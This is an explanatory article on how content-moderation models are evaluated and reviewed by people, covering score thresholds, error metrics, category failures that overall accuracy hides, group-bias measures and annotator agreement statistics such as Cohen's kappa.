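# Human review of content-moderation models: finding failures that overall accuracy hides

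## What moderation models do and where people check them

Content moderation is the work of applying an online platform's written rules to what its users post. On large platforms machines do most of it. A moderation model is a classifier or language model that judges whether a post, image or message breaks a policy, and other software acts on that judgment, often before any person has looked at the content. Meta, in *How technology detects violations* (2023), wrote that most removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to submit their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database, under Article 24(5) of the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion such statements from the previous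 six months and classed 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. (The count takes in product listings on marketplaces, so it is only partly about speech.)

A moderation model can be right nearly all the time and still fail badly on one kind of content, such as coded incitement or quoted slurs. People check these models at several points, but only some of those checks can reveal this kind of failure. The others only correct the individual decision being reviewed.

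### One post, from policy to appeal

Suppose a local newspaper posts a report of a criminal trial that quotes the slur the defendant shouted at his victim. The platform's policy bans slurs used to attack people but permits quoting them in news coverage, so the post is within the rules.

The moderation model takes the text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for hate speech, say 0.91. The platform's staff have chosen a threshold and the action to take when a score exceeds it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether content is hate speech and a separate enforcement system that deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a human review team. A platform might remove everything above 0.9, queue everything between 0.6 and 0.9 for a reviewer (a person who checks decisions that a model has made or proposed), and leave the rest alone. Under that rule, the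 platform removes the newspaper's post without anyone on its staff seeing it, whereas a score of 0.75 would have sent the post to a reviewer.

Content also enters the system through user reports, but a person may not read every one. According to Meta, its technology acts on or closes reports about items it can analyze. Meta triages the rest, putting the potentially most harmful content at the front of the queue.

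The newspaper can appeal. In the EU, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide such appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). If the platform upholds the removal, the newspaper can take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body.

Much of this sequence depends on the threshold. In a worked example in *Moderation*, OpenAI's documentation for its scoring service, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. With a lower threshold, a platform catches more violations but also removes more permitted posts. Scores are also easy to mistake for probabilities. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the scoring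 service Perspective, normalized its scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. The proportion in real comment sections is very different, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten comments with that score are toxic. Researchers nonetheless set the threshold at 0.7 or another convenient score, often without reporting which.

### The models in use in 2026

The trained classifier is the oldest design still in use. Annotators, the people who label content to build training or test data, mark thousands of examples as violating or permitted, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels. As OpenAI points out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer what the policy prohibits from the labeled examples, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. It is fast and cheap to run. Detoxify,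 a widely used open classifier, shows how this design can fail on the newspaper's post. Its documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, warns that profanity scores as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

Many sites use a company's classifier, paid or free, instead of running their own. They send in text and get scores back. Perspective was the best known of these services. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and offered it for free. At its peak, it processed 500 million requests a day, including traffic from the comment systems of the *New York Times* and other publishers. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service is closing and will stay active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February, and it offers customers no direct help in moving to another service. It says it is closing Perspective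 because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

The closure matters because much of the published evidence on how well such models work concerns Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Nobody can rerun those tests after December, so they have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets. Reruns were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When one research team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. An error rate measured one year may not apply to the model offered under the same name the next year.

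OpenAI's moderation service is still available and has the same weakness. It scores text and images in 13 categories. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns customers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. It also advises them to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and suggests using them to fill human-review queues.

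The newest design is a language model that takes the policy as text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also take a policy as part of the prompt. If a platform's staff notice that their policy doesn't cover quotation, they can add a sentence and try again without retraining the model. But the definition of a violation now depends on whoever writes the prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

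These language models have not replaced the classifiers. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the larger model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier and passes only the relevant content to a reasoning model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same arrangement more generally, with platforms keeping the large models for gray-area cases such as sarcasm. If the small classifier gives a coded threat a low score, the threat never reaches the more capable model. Meta told users in January 2025 that it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some content before enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's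 Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. In March 2026 it announced that such systems would take over work from outside moderators, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

### Counting errors

Scoring any of these models requires gold labels, the human judgments that are treated as correct. In one large collection of news comments, for example, a comment is labeled toxic if at least half of the crowd workers who rated it called it toxic. Gold labels can be wrong, and their errors affect everything computed from them.

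Take 10,000 invented posts, of which 200 break the policy according to their gold labels. The model flags 250.

| | Gold label: violating | Gold label: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Model does not flag it | 50 (false negatives) | 9,700 (true negatives) | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags, which is 150 of 200, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, which is 150 of 250, or 60 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the model flags, which is 100 of 9,800, or about 1 percent. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the gold labels, which is 9,850 of 10,000, or 98.5 percent. Prevalence is the share of all content that belongs to a given category, and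 for violating posts in this table it is 2 percent.

The same hundred mistakes are 1 percent of all posts and 40 percent of the flagged ones. Platforms publish both kinds of figure. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. The same passage gives precision as more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so up to about one in eight Instagram removals may have been a mistake. The share of all content wrongly removed can be this low because Meta removes less than 1 percent of what people post, but a newspaper whose post was removed will care more about precision. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

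Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the people who supply the labels. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in one quarter. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how people labeled the samples.

### Three jobs under one name

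Companies and regulators often say that a moderation system has a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers three different jobs. A platform can do one of them well while neglecting the others.

One job of human reviewers is to make the final decision on individual cases when a model's score is uncertain. At Meta, those decisions also become training material for the model. These reviewers see only the cases that the routing rule sends them. In the example above, they never see the newspaper's post, whose score was too high, or a coded threat that scored 0.05. So their caseload doesn't show how often the system errs, however carefully they handle it.

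Auditors estimate an error rate by drawing an audit sample, a set of decisions picked by a known random rule, and labeling it again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates its own precision. Staff sample content that Meta has acted on, label each item as violating or not, and publish a range to allow for sampling error. Because labelers also make mistakes, two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties.

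An audit of this design can find only false positives. To estimate recall, auditors also have to sample posts that the model let through, which is laborious. In the table above, the 50 missed violations are among 9,750 unflagged posts, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain about five violations.

Appeals differ from other checks because the affected users choose the cases. The European Commission, in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels and that the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. These high reversal rates are not the error rates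 of the underlying systems, because people tend to appeal decisions they think are wrong, and many people with a good case never appeal.

Appeals can still show where enforcement may be flawed and should be measured. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies, disagreed with the platforms in 65 percent of the cases it decided about removals under rules on restricted goods. It says its work is starting to reveal patterns of flawed enforcement.

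### Correcting one error and diagnosing a failure

When the newspaper appeals, a reviewer reads the article, recognizes a quotation in a court report and restores the post. This solves the newspaper's problem but doesn't change the model, so if another paper covers the same trial the next day and quotes the same word, it will lose its post too. Even if the reviewer's decision goes into the next round of training data, it is one example among many thousands, with no note explaining that the reviewer restored the post because the word was a quotation.

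To diagnose a model, reviewers check whether it gets a particular kind of post wrong, and why. A category is a kind of content that people can evaluate separately, whether they define it by policy rule, target group, language or form of expression. News reports that quote slurs are one example. Suppose the 9,800 permitted posts in the table include 40 such reports and the model flags 30 of them. The false-positive rate in that category is 75 percent, against about 1 percent for permitted posts in general. A category failure is an error rate in one category that is far above the model's overall rate and has a common cause, so this example qualifies if the 30 errors share a cause.

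The error could have several causes. The training examples may have contained slurs almost only in attacks, or annotators may have labeled quotations as violations and the model learned their mistake. The software may also have cut the article short before scoring it. Perspective, for example, scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Relabeling examples would not fix truncated input, but reviewers can rarely tell from the appeal file for a single restored post which explanation is right.

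*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of language models as labelers of online comments, traced some of a model's false flags to second-person pronouns. Among news comments that crowd workers had judged non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" and 51 percent of those that used second-person words four times or more. Individual human raters flagged 6 and 10 percent of the same two groups. Yue and Vance then edited comments to change only the pronouns. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic and the same sentence with "they" non-toxic. A reviewer handling appeals could have correctly reversed every such flag without suspecting the pronoun. The usual measures of agreement with human labels, such as Cohen's kappa, did not reveal the problem either. The study was about measurement for research, not removals by a platform,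 but the same error in a live system would affect people who are merely talking to each other.

Structured review is human review with a fixed sampling rule, written criteria and recorded reasons for each error. For the quoted slurs, reviewers might draw 200 posts at random from all those that contain a slur inside quotation marks, including posts the model left alone. They would apply a written test of what counts as reporting and note the apparent cause of each wrong decision: the quotation, missing context, a bad gold label or an unclear rule. An audit that records only "right" or "wrong" gives an error rate but doesn't explain the errors. An appeals team may record careful reasons, but it can't estimate how common a problem is from its cases because they weren't drawn at random.

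## How overall accuracy hides a failing category

The main evidence about a model is its score on a test set, until someone at the platform suspects a problem with quoted slurs or coded threats. That score is often overall accuracy, which barely changes when the model fails in a small category.

### An average weighted by size

Another invented test set has 10,000 posts, this time sorted by category. Of these, 9,000 are permitted, and the rest are spam, harassment or coded incitement, meaning calls to violence in wording that looks harmless to outsiders.

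| Category | Posts | Share of posts | Errors | Accuracy in category | Points of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 9,000 | 90% | 90 wrongly flagged | 99% | 89.10 |
| Spam | 800 | 8% | 40 missed | 95% | 7.60 |
| Harassment | 150 | 1.5% | 15 missed | 90% | 1.35 |
| Coded incitement | 50 | 0.5% | 40 missed | 20% | 0.10 |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 185 | 98.15% | 98.15 |

Each category contributes its own accuracy multiplied by its share of the posts:

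0.90 × 99 + 0.08 × 95 + 0.015 × 90 + 0.005 × 20 = 98.15

Overall accuracy is the average of the category accuracies, weighted by how common each category is. Within a violating category, the only possible error is a miss, so accuracy equals recall. This model misses four out of five calls to violence, but its overall accuracy is still above 98 percent.

Suppose engineers raise recall on coded incitement from 20 to 90 percent. The model now catches 45 of the 50 posts instead of 10, and accuracy rises by 0.005 × 70, or 0.35 points. That is not much more than the variation from chance, which can move accuracy by about a quarter of a point in either direction between random test sets of this size. The engineers could gain the same 0.35 points by cutting the wrongly flagged permitted posts from 90 to 55, without catching any more incitement. Accuracy would even rise by 0.1 points if an update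 removed 20 false flags but made the model miss all coded incitement.

The category may be much rarer on a live platform. If it makes up one post in 10,000, catching all of it rather than none raises overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Recall, F1 and macro-averages

Recall leaves out the permitted posts, which make up nine-tenths of the posts counted in overall accuracy. The model catches 905 of the 1,000 violating posts, so its overall recall is 90.5 percent. Fixing the failure on coded incitement would raise recall to 94 percent, a change ten times as large as the change in accuracy. But 90.5 percent still looks respectable, because recall is also an average weighted by category size, and 80 percent of the violations are spam.

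F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. For this model it is 0.91. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models as judges, points out that F1 ignores true negatives and shifts with prevalence. Doubling the permitted posts in the example to 18,000, with the same 1 percent false-positive rate, lowers F1 to 0.87 although the model has not changed. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of permitted posts that the model leaves alone. That cures the dependence on prevalence between the two classes. It doesn't help with coded incitement, since it still pools all violations, and it comes to 94.75 percent here. (Cohen's kappa is also high for this model, at about 0.9.)

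Macro-averaging helps more. The evaluator computes a score for each class and takes the unweighted mean, so a class of 50 posts counts as much as a class of 9,000. But this works only if the failing category is one of the classes. Many moderation tests have just two classes, violating and permitted, and the model's macro-averaged F1 on those is about 0.95. If the evaluator instead averages recall over spam, harassment and coded incitement, the result is 68 percent, which is low enough to cause alarm. Three mediocre categories could give the same average, though, so the evaluator still has to check recall for each category.

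Macro-averaged F1 can also mislead. A category with perfect precision and 60 percent recall has an F1 of 0.75, and so does one with 60 percent precision and perfect recall. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that the macro-average likewise doesn't distinguish false positives from misses. Researchers also use the name for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other averages precision and recall across classes before combining them. According to *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019), the two can rank the same classifiers differently, and the second can give a heavily biased classifier a misleadingly high score. The example has a more basic problem. A wrongly flagged permitted post belongs to none of the violating categories, so unless the model's output identifies the rule being applied, we can calculate recall for each category but not precision.

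### What category scores reveal

Published figures for separate categories can vary widely. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, tested OpenAI's omni-moderation model on 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. The model detected 95 percent in its two best categories, 46 percent in privacy and 38 percent in its worst. The average of the 11 rates is 74 percent. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation had a precision of 98.2 percent and a recall of 30.4 percent on sexually explicit images made by AI, so a reviewer who checked only the flagged images would find almost no errors and would not see the explicit images it missed.

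*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on 1,500 social-media videos. The task was brand safety, which means identifying videos that advertisers don't want next to their ads. There were 500 videos in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Each model received a video's accompanying text, a transcript and either the video itself or frames from it, then answered yes-or-no questions about its content.

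| Model | Overall F1 | Recall: drugs, alcohol, tobacco | Recall: death, injury, conflict | Recall: children's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash differ by only 0.04 in overall F1, but of the 276 videos that showed death, injury or conflict, GPT-4o missed about 100 and Gemini about 14. This category made up a third of the test videos. The overall scores could have been even closer if the test had matched the proportions of an ordinary video feed.

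All of the paper's authors work at Zefr, which sells brand-safety services to advertisers and has a commercial interest in how people and models compare. The paper puts human reviewers at an F1 of 0.98, well ahead of every model. That figure comes from a senior team member who checked a sample of the reviewers' work, so it measures how often one colleague corrected another. Differences between categories within one model are less affected by this problem, although they also depend on Zefr's labels. The models are now several generations old. Levi and colleagues add that the models generally did worse on content in languages other than English, which made up about two-thirds of the set. Their table shows the failure on violent content, but they give no scores by language, so readers can't tell how large that failure is.

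### Misses and false alarms

Two models with similar accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) put seven existing safety benchmarks into one format, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. Each model had to decide whether to flag each item. Gemma-2-9B was right on 83 percent and gpt-4.1-mini on 85 percent. Gemma flagged 27 percent of the benign items and missed under 8 percent of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6 percent of the benign items and missed 25 percent of the harmful ones. A platform that switched from one to the other would see almost the same accuracy but very different complaints.

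At the extremes, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of benign items, including a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of harmful items. OLMo passed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. These averages also hide variation between benchmarks. OLMo missed 94 percent of the harmful items from one benchmark and 16 percent of those from another.

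Hu balanced the items so that a model could not look good by flagging everything, but a balanced test has its own weights, and real traffic has others. He scores the cost of a model as

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. With λ set to 1, R is simply the expected error rate. On the balanced items, Qwen2.5-32B had 86 percent accuracy and OLMo 68 percent. If 5 percent of the content is harmful and the error rates stay the same, OLMo's accuracy becomes 88 percent and Qwen's 82 percent. So the model that misses more than half of all harm comes out on top, for the same reason that coded incitement vanished from the 10,000 posts. If a miss costs as much as ten false alarms, Qwen is the better choice again.

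On average, the dedicated moderation models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose ones, but two of the four missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma flagged under 4 percent of benign items but missed half of the harmful ones. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu found that it missed most of the harms in a benchmark that covers more types.

These error profiles depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Before the swap, OLMo missed 80 percent of the immoral actions in an ethics benchmark and flagged 3 percent of the acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 2 percent and flagged 73 percent. The benchmark is also English-only, and its results have no breakdown by target group or dialect.

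### Measures for groups of people

The best-known attempt to measure failures by group came from Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, built on a standard measure called AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. AUC needs no threshold, so it describes the scores themselves. Borkan and colleagues computed it in three ways for each identity group, comparing comments that mention the group with the rest, which they call the background:

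- Subgroup AUC takes both comments from those that mention the group. A low value means that the model can't tell abuse from harmless talk within the group.
- Background-positive, subgroup-negative AUC takes the toxic comment from the background and the non-toxic one from the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group outscore real abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives.
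- Background-negative, subgroup-positive AUC takes the non-toxic comment from the background and the toxic one from the group. A low value means that abuse mentioning the group gets scores too low to stand out, which leads to misses.

The test used 77,000 sentences built from templates. For the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective's toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, meaning it could separate toxic from harmless sentences when both contained the word. But its background-positive, subgroup-negative AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later version, trained to reduce the bias, raised this second AUC to 0.91.

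Two more measures, the average equality gaps, pick up smaller shifts by comparing comments with the same label. Each gap is one half minus the probability that a background comment outscores one about the group, so it is 0 when neither tends to score higher and can reach 0.5 in either direction. In the later version of the model, harmless sentences with the word "queer" rarely outscored toxic ones (0.98), but scored well above other harmless sentences (a gap of 0.38). Whether that matters depends on the platform's threshold. Borkan and colleagues caution that a measure can cover all thresholds without every threshold working equally well.

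Borkan and colleagues also released Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels that is still in use. Crowd workers had marked 450,000 of them for the identities they mention. The real comments revealed more bias than the template sentences. The measures were a considerable advance on a single accuracy figure, but they can only compare groups that somebody has listed. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not comprehensive. They chose identities partly because there would be enough examples, and they reported results only for those with more than 100 short comments. Coded incitement may not mention an identity, in which case their results would not cover it.

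### Rare and undefined categories

A listed category can still have too few posts to measure recall reliably. The model in the first example caught 10 of 50 coded posts. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is 11 to 33 percent for its true recall. That range is wide, but even the top of it is clearly bad. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about five coded posts. If a model caught one of five, the interval would be 4 to 62 percent, and an evaluator could not tell whether the model was failing.

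Crossing categories makes the shortage worse. With 12 policy rules, 10 languages and 15 target groups there are 1,800 combinations, and 10,000 posts spread evenly would put fewer than six in each. Because groups can be this small, *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, attaches a confidence interval to every estimate. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into "other". A failing group is then left out or hidden in another average. That paper replaces separate calculations for each group with a regression and reports usable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 cases.

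Failures can depend on the combination of dialect and type of harm. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties and tested how safely language models responded. They measured how much each model's safety changed on average from the standard language to a dialect, and then how far each type of harm departed from that average. The average could hide types of harm on which a model became less safe. The study tested chatbot answers rather than the moderation of posts, but a platform that reports one figure for "Arabic" also risks hiding such failures.

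Measuring accuracy by category can't reveal failures in a category that nobody has defined. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases on which the model does worse. They found performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. These subsets tended to be rare and poorly labeled, with subtle distinguishing features, or the model had relied on a misleading cue. Coded incitement has most of these characteristics.

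Software can suggest where to look for failures. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses a neural network's internal representations to estimate subclasses that nobody labeled, based on evidence that the representations often carry information about them. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) applies a group-discovery method to medical data to see whether it reveals performance gaps that divisions by age or sex miss. A discovered group is only a candidate, so someone still has to read the cases and work out what they have in common, or write tests for a failure they already suspect.

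### One text under three rules

Benchmarks create undefined categories when they merge several rules into one label. A text may be labelled "unsafe" for its wording, its author's intent or its instructions for doing harm. A model that responds only to wording can match many of those labels. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separated the three rules to test whether models apply the one they are given.

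Existing datasets had no labels for the separate rules, so Zhang and colleagues derived them with a method they call DECO, for Diagnostic Evaluation of Content. GPT-4.1 read each text and gave it six scores from 0 to 10, without seeing any of the rules. The scores measured sensitive wording, harmful themes, the author's support or encouragement, steps or methods, vivid and concrete detail, and the author's distance from the subject, as in criticism, quotation or neutral reporting. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels.

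| Criterion | What makes a text unsafe | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Surface expression | Explicit, repeated, severe or dominant sensitive wording | Score 1 above 2 |
| Intent | The author expresses, endorses or encourages harm | Scores 2 and 3 both above 3, and score 3 exceeds score 6 by more than 2 |
| Actionable instruction | The text itself gives methods or details that a reader could imitate | Score 2 above 3, and score 4 or score 5 above 4 |

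The newspaper's court report might score 5 for wording, 6 for harmful themes, 0 for support and 9 for distance. It would then be unsafe under the surface criterion but safe under the intent criterion.

Zhang and colleagues had four models judge texts from four datasets, under one criterion at a time. They measured accuracy on each criterion separately, then on pairs of answers about the same text, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Same-label pair accuracy covers texts on which two criteria call for the same answer, and different-label pair accuracy covers texts on which they call for opposite answers. A model that ignores the criterion can still score fairly well on each criterion separately, but it does worse on pairs. Suppose one text is unsafe under both criteria, a second is unsafe only under the first criterion, and a third is unsafe only under the second. A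 model that always answers "unsafe" gets two of the three texts right under each criterion, but only one of the three pairs.

| Model | Accuracy for intent, X-Sensitive | Recall for intent, X-Sensitive | Different-label pair accuracy, intent against instruction, Toxic-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
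| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

X-Sensitive is a set of social-media posts on subjects such as drugs, sex and self-harm. With its original merged labels, Gemini had an accuracy of 0.84 and a recall of 0.94. Under the intent criterion, its accuracy rose to 0.93 while its recall fell to 0.30. Both can happen because accuracy weights each category by its size, and few of the texts were unsafe for intent. Gemini missed 70 percent of those texts, but its errors of all kinds came to 7 percent of the set, so those texts made up at most about a tenth of it. A program that called everything safe would have had an accuracy of about 0.9 or better. Someone choosing a model by accuracy would pick Gemini over Llama, which caught more than twice the share of texts with harmful intent.

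The surface criterion produced the opposite error. On the two datasets for which Zhang and colleagues plotted error rates, all four models wrongly flagged far more texts than they missed. One wrongly flagged text used a mild swear word in a complaint about a film.

On Toxic-Chat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, every model got less than a quarter of the different-label pairs right, which is worse than two coin flips would do. These low scores mean that the models usually gave the same answer under both criteria. Llama, for example, correctly judged "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" unsafe for intent, but also judged it unsafe for instruction, although the question contains no instructions. Models did better when one of the two criteria was surface expression, and Gemini got 75 percent of the different-label pairs right for surface against intent on X-Sensitive.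 The models can often tell wording from intent but tend to treat intent and instruction as a single judgment.

The reliability of these figures depends on the labels, which come from GPT-4.1's scores and thresholds that the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues had five people with a background in language processing label 200 texts, including extra cases where the criteria disagree. Their majority label matched the derived label on 82 percent of texts for surface expression, 84 percent for intent and 98 percent for instruction, excluding texts with no clear majority. For intent, any two of the five agreed with each other on only 71 percent of texts.

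That is decent support for the labels overall but weaker support for the recall of 0.30. When unsafe texts are rare, a few wrong labels can distort recall badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are truly unsafe for intent, and the formula labels all 50 correctly but also marks 5 percent of the safe texts as unsafe. Nearly half of the "unsafe" labels would then be wrong, and a perfect model would have a measured recall of about 51 percent. The validation sample was not a random draw from X-Sensitive, so it can't show how common such mistakes are there.

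The result on intent versus instruction is firmer. The human labels supported the instruction criterion best, and when Zhang and colleagues made the thresholds stricter, different-label pair accuracy on Toxic-Chat stayed between 0.04 and 0.14. But the result covers only four models, none of them its maker's newest. The six scores also leave out who is speaking, whom the text targets and what came earlier in the conversation, which often gives a coded threat its meaning.

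## Why high agreement can coexist with systematic error

Zhang and colleagues checked their derived labels by measuring how often their annotators agreed with one another and how often the annotators' majority matched the label. Evaluations of moderation models use the same two comparisons and often report both with the same statistic, which makes them easy to confuse. Neither comparison shows that a model judges coded threats or quoted slurs correctly, because two labelers can agree on a mistake, or agree on nearly everything while their few disagreements all fall in one category.

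### Agreement between people and agreement with gold labels

Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, set out to measure six types of hostile rhetoric, such as scapegoating and dehumanization, in 2.86 million posts from the 2024 US election. Two trained annotators labeled a sample independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then settled the disagreements, dropped the cases they couldn't settle, and compared five language models with the settled labels. The best model scored 0.59. The 0.64 measures how consistently two people applied the definitions, while the 0.59 measures how closely a model reproduced the settled labels. Dropping the unsettled cases makes such a test easier than moderating live traffic, where someone has to decide those cases too.

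Annotator agreement and model accuracy would both stay high if all the annotators misread the policy in the same way. Suppose a platform's written policy allows news reports to quote slurs, but its annotation guidelines tell annotators to mark slurs and don't mention quotation. Three annotators read a newspaper's court report that quotes a slur, and all mark it as violating. Their majority vote becomes the gold label. A model trained on such labels also flags the post, and every statistic computed from these labels counts the removal as correct.

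For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. Using terms from measurement theory, they call labels reliable if repeating the work gives the same result, and valid if they capture the concept they are meant to represent. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but they say that treating it as evidence of validity is a mistake, since annotators may share a flawed assumption or resolve an ambiguous instruction in the same wrong way.

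Statisticians sometimes use "validity" more loosely. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that agreement between a rater and a gold standard is often called validity. In content moderation, validity in this sense is only as good as the gold standard, which is often a majority vote among annotators who have been checked only for agreement with each other.

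### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two labelers give the same label. When a model's labels are compared with gold labels, it equals overall accuracy and has the same weaknesses. It can also be high just because one label dominates. For example, two people who each mark a random 1 percent of posts as violating will agree on about 98 percent of all posts.

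Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement we would expect if each labeler kept their overall flagging rate but chose which items to flag at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

The test set contains 10,000 posts in four categories, and 1,000 of them violate the policy. The model flags 995 posts, 905 of them correctly, and does not flag 8,910 of the permitted posts.

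Po = (905 + 8,910) / 10,000 = 0.9815

Pe = 0.0995 × 0.10 + 0.9005 × 0.90 = 0.8204

κ = (0.9815 − 0.8204) / (1 − 0.8204) = 0.90

Researchers commonly describe a kappa above 0.8 as "almost perfect". This model catches 10 of the 50 posts with coded incitement, but kappa would be 0.89 if it caught none of them and 0.92 if it caught all 50. The correction for chance accounts for the large number of permitted posts, but among violating posts, the 800 spam posts still affect the score far more than the 50 with coded incitement.

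Agreement among annotators has the same problem. Say two annotators label 900 possible spam posts and 100 possible coded threats. Each marks half of the spam set as violating, and they agree on 98 percent of it, which gives a kappa of 0.96. They agree on only half of the coded threats, as they would by tossing coins, so kappa there is 0. Pooled over all 1,000 posts, kappa is 0.86. If a team publishes only the pooled figure, its labels for coded threats will seem reliable.

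### When violations are rare

Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as one of two paradoxes, and Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with small tables of 100 cases. In one table, two raters agree on 85 cases, each says "yes" about half the time, and kappa is 0.70. In another, they also agree on 85 cases, but one says "yes" 90 times and the other 85 times. Chance alone would then produce 78 percent agreement, which leaves little room to improve on chance, and kappa is 0.32.

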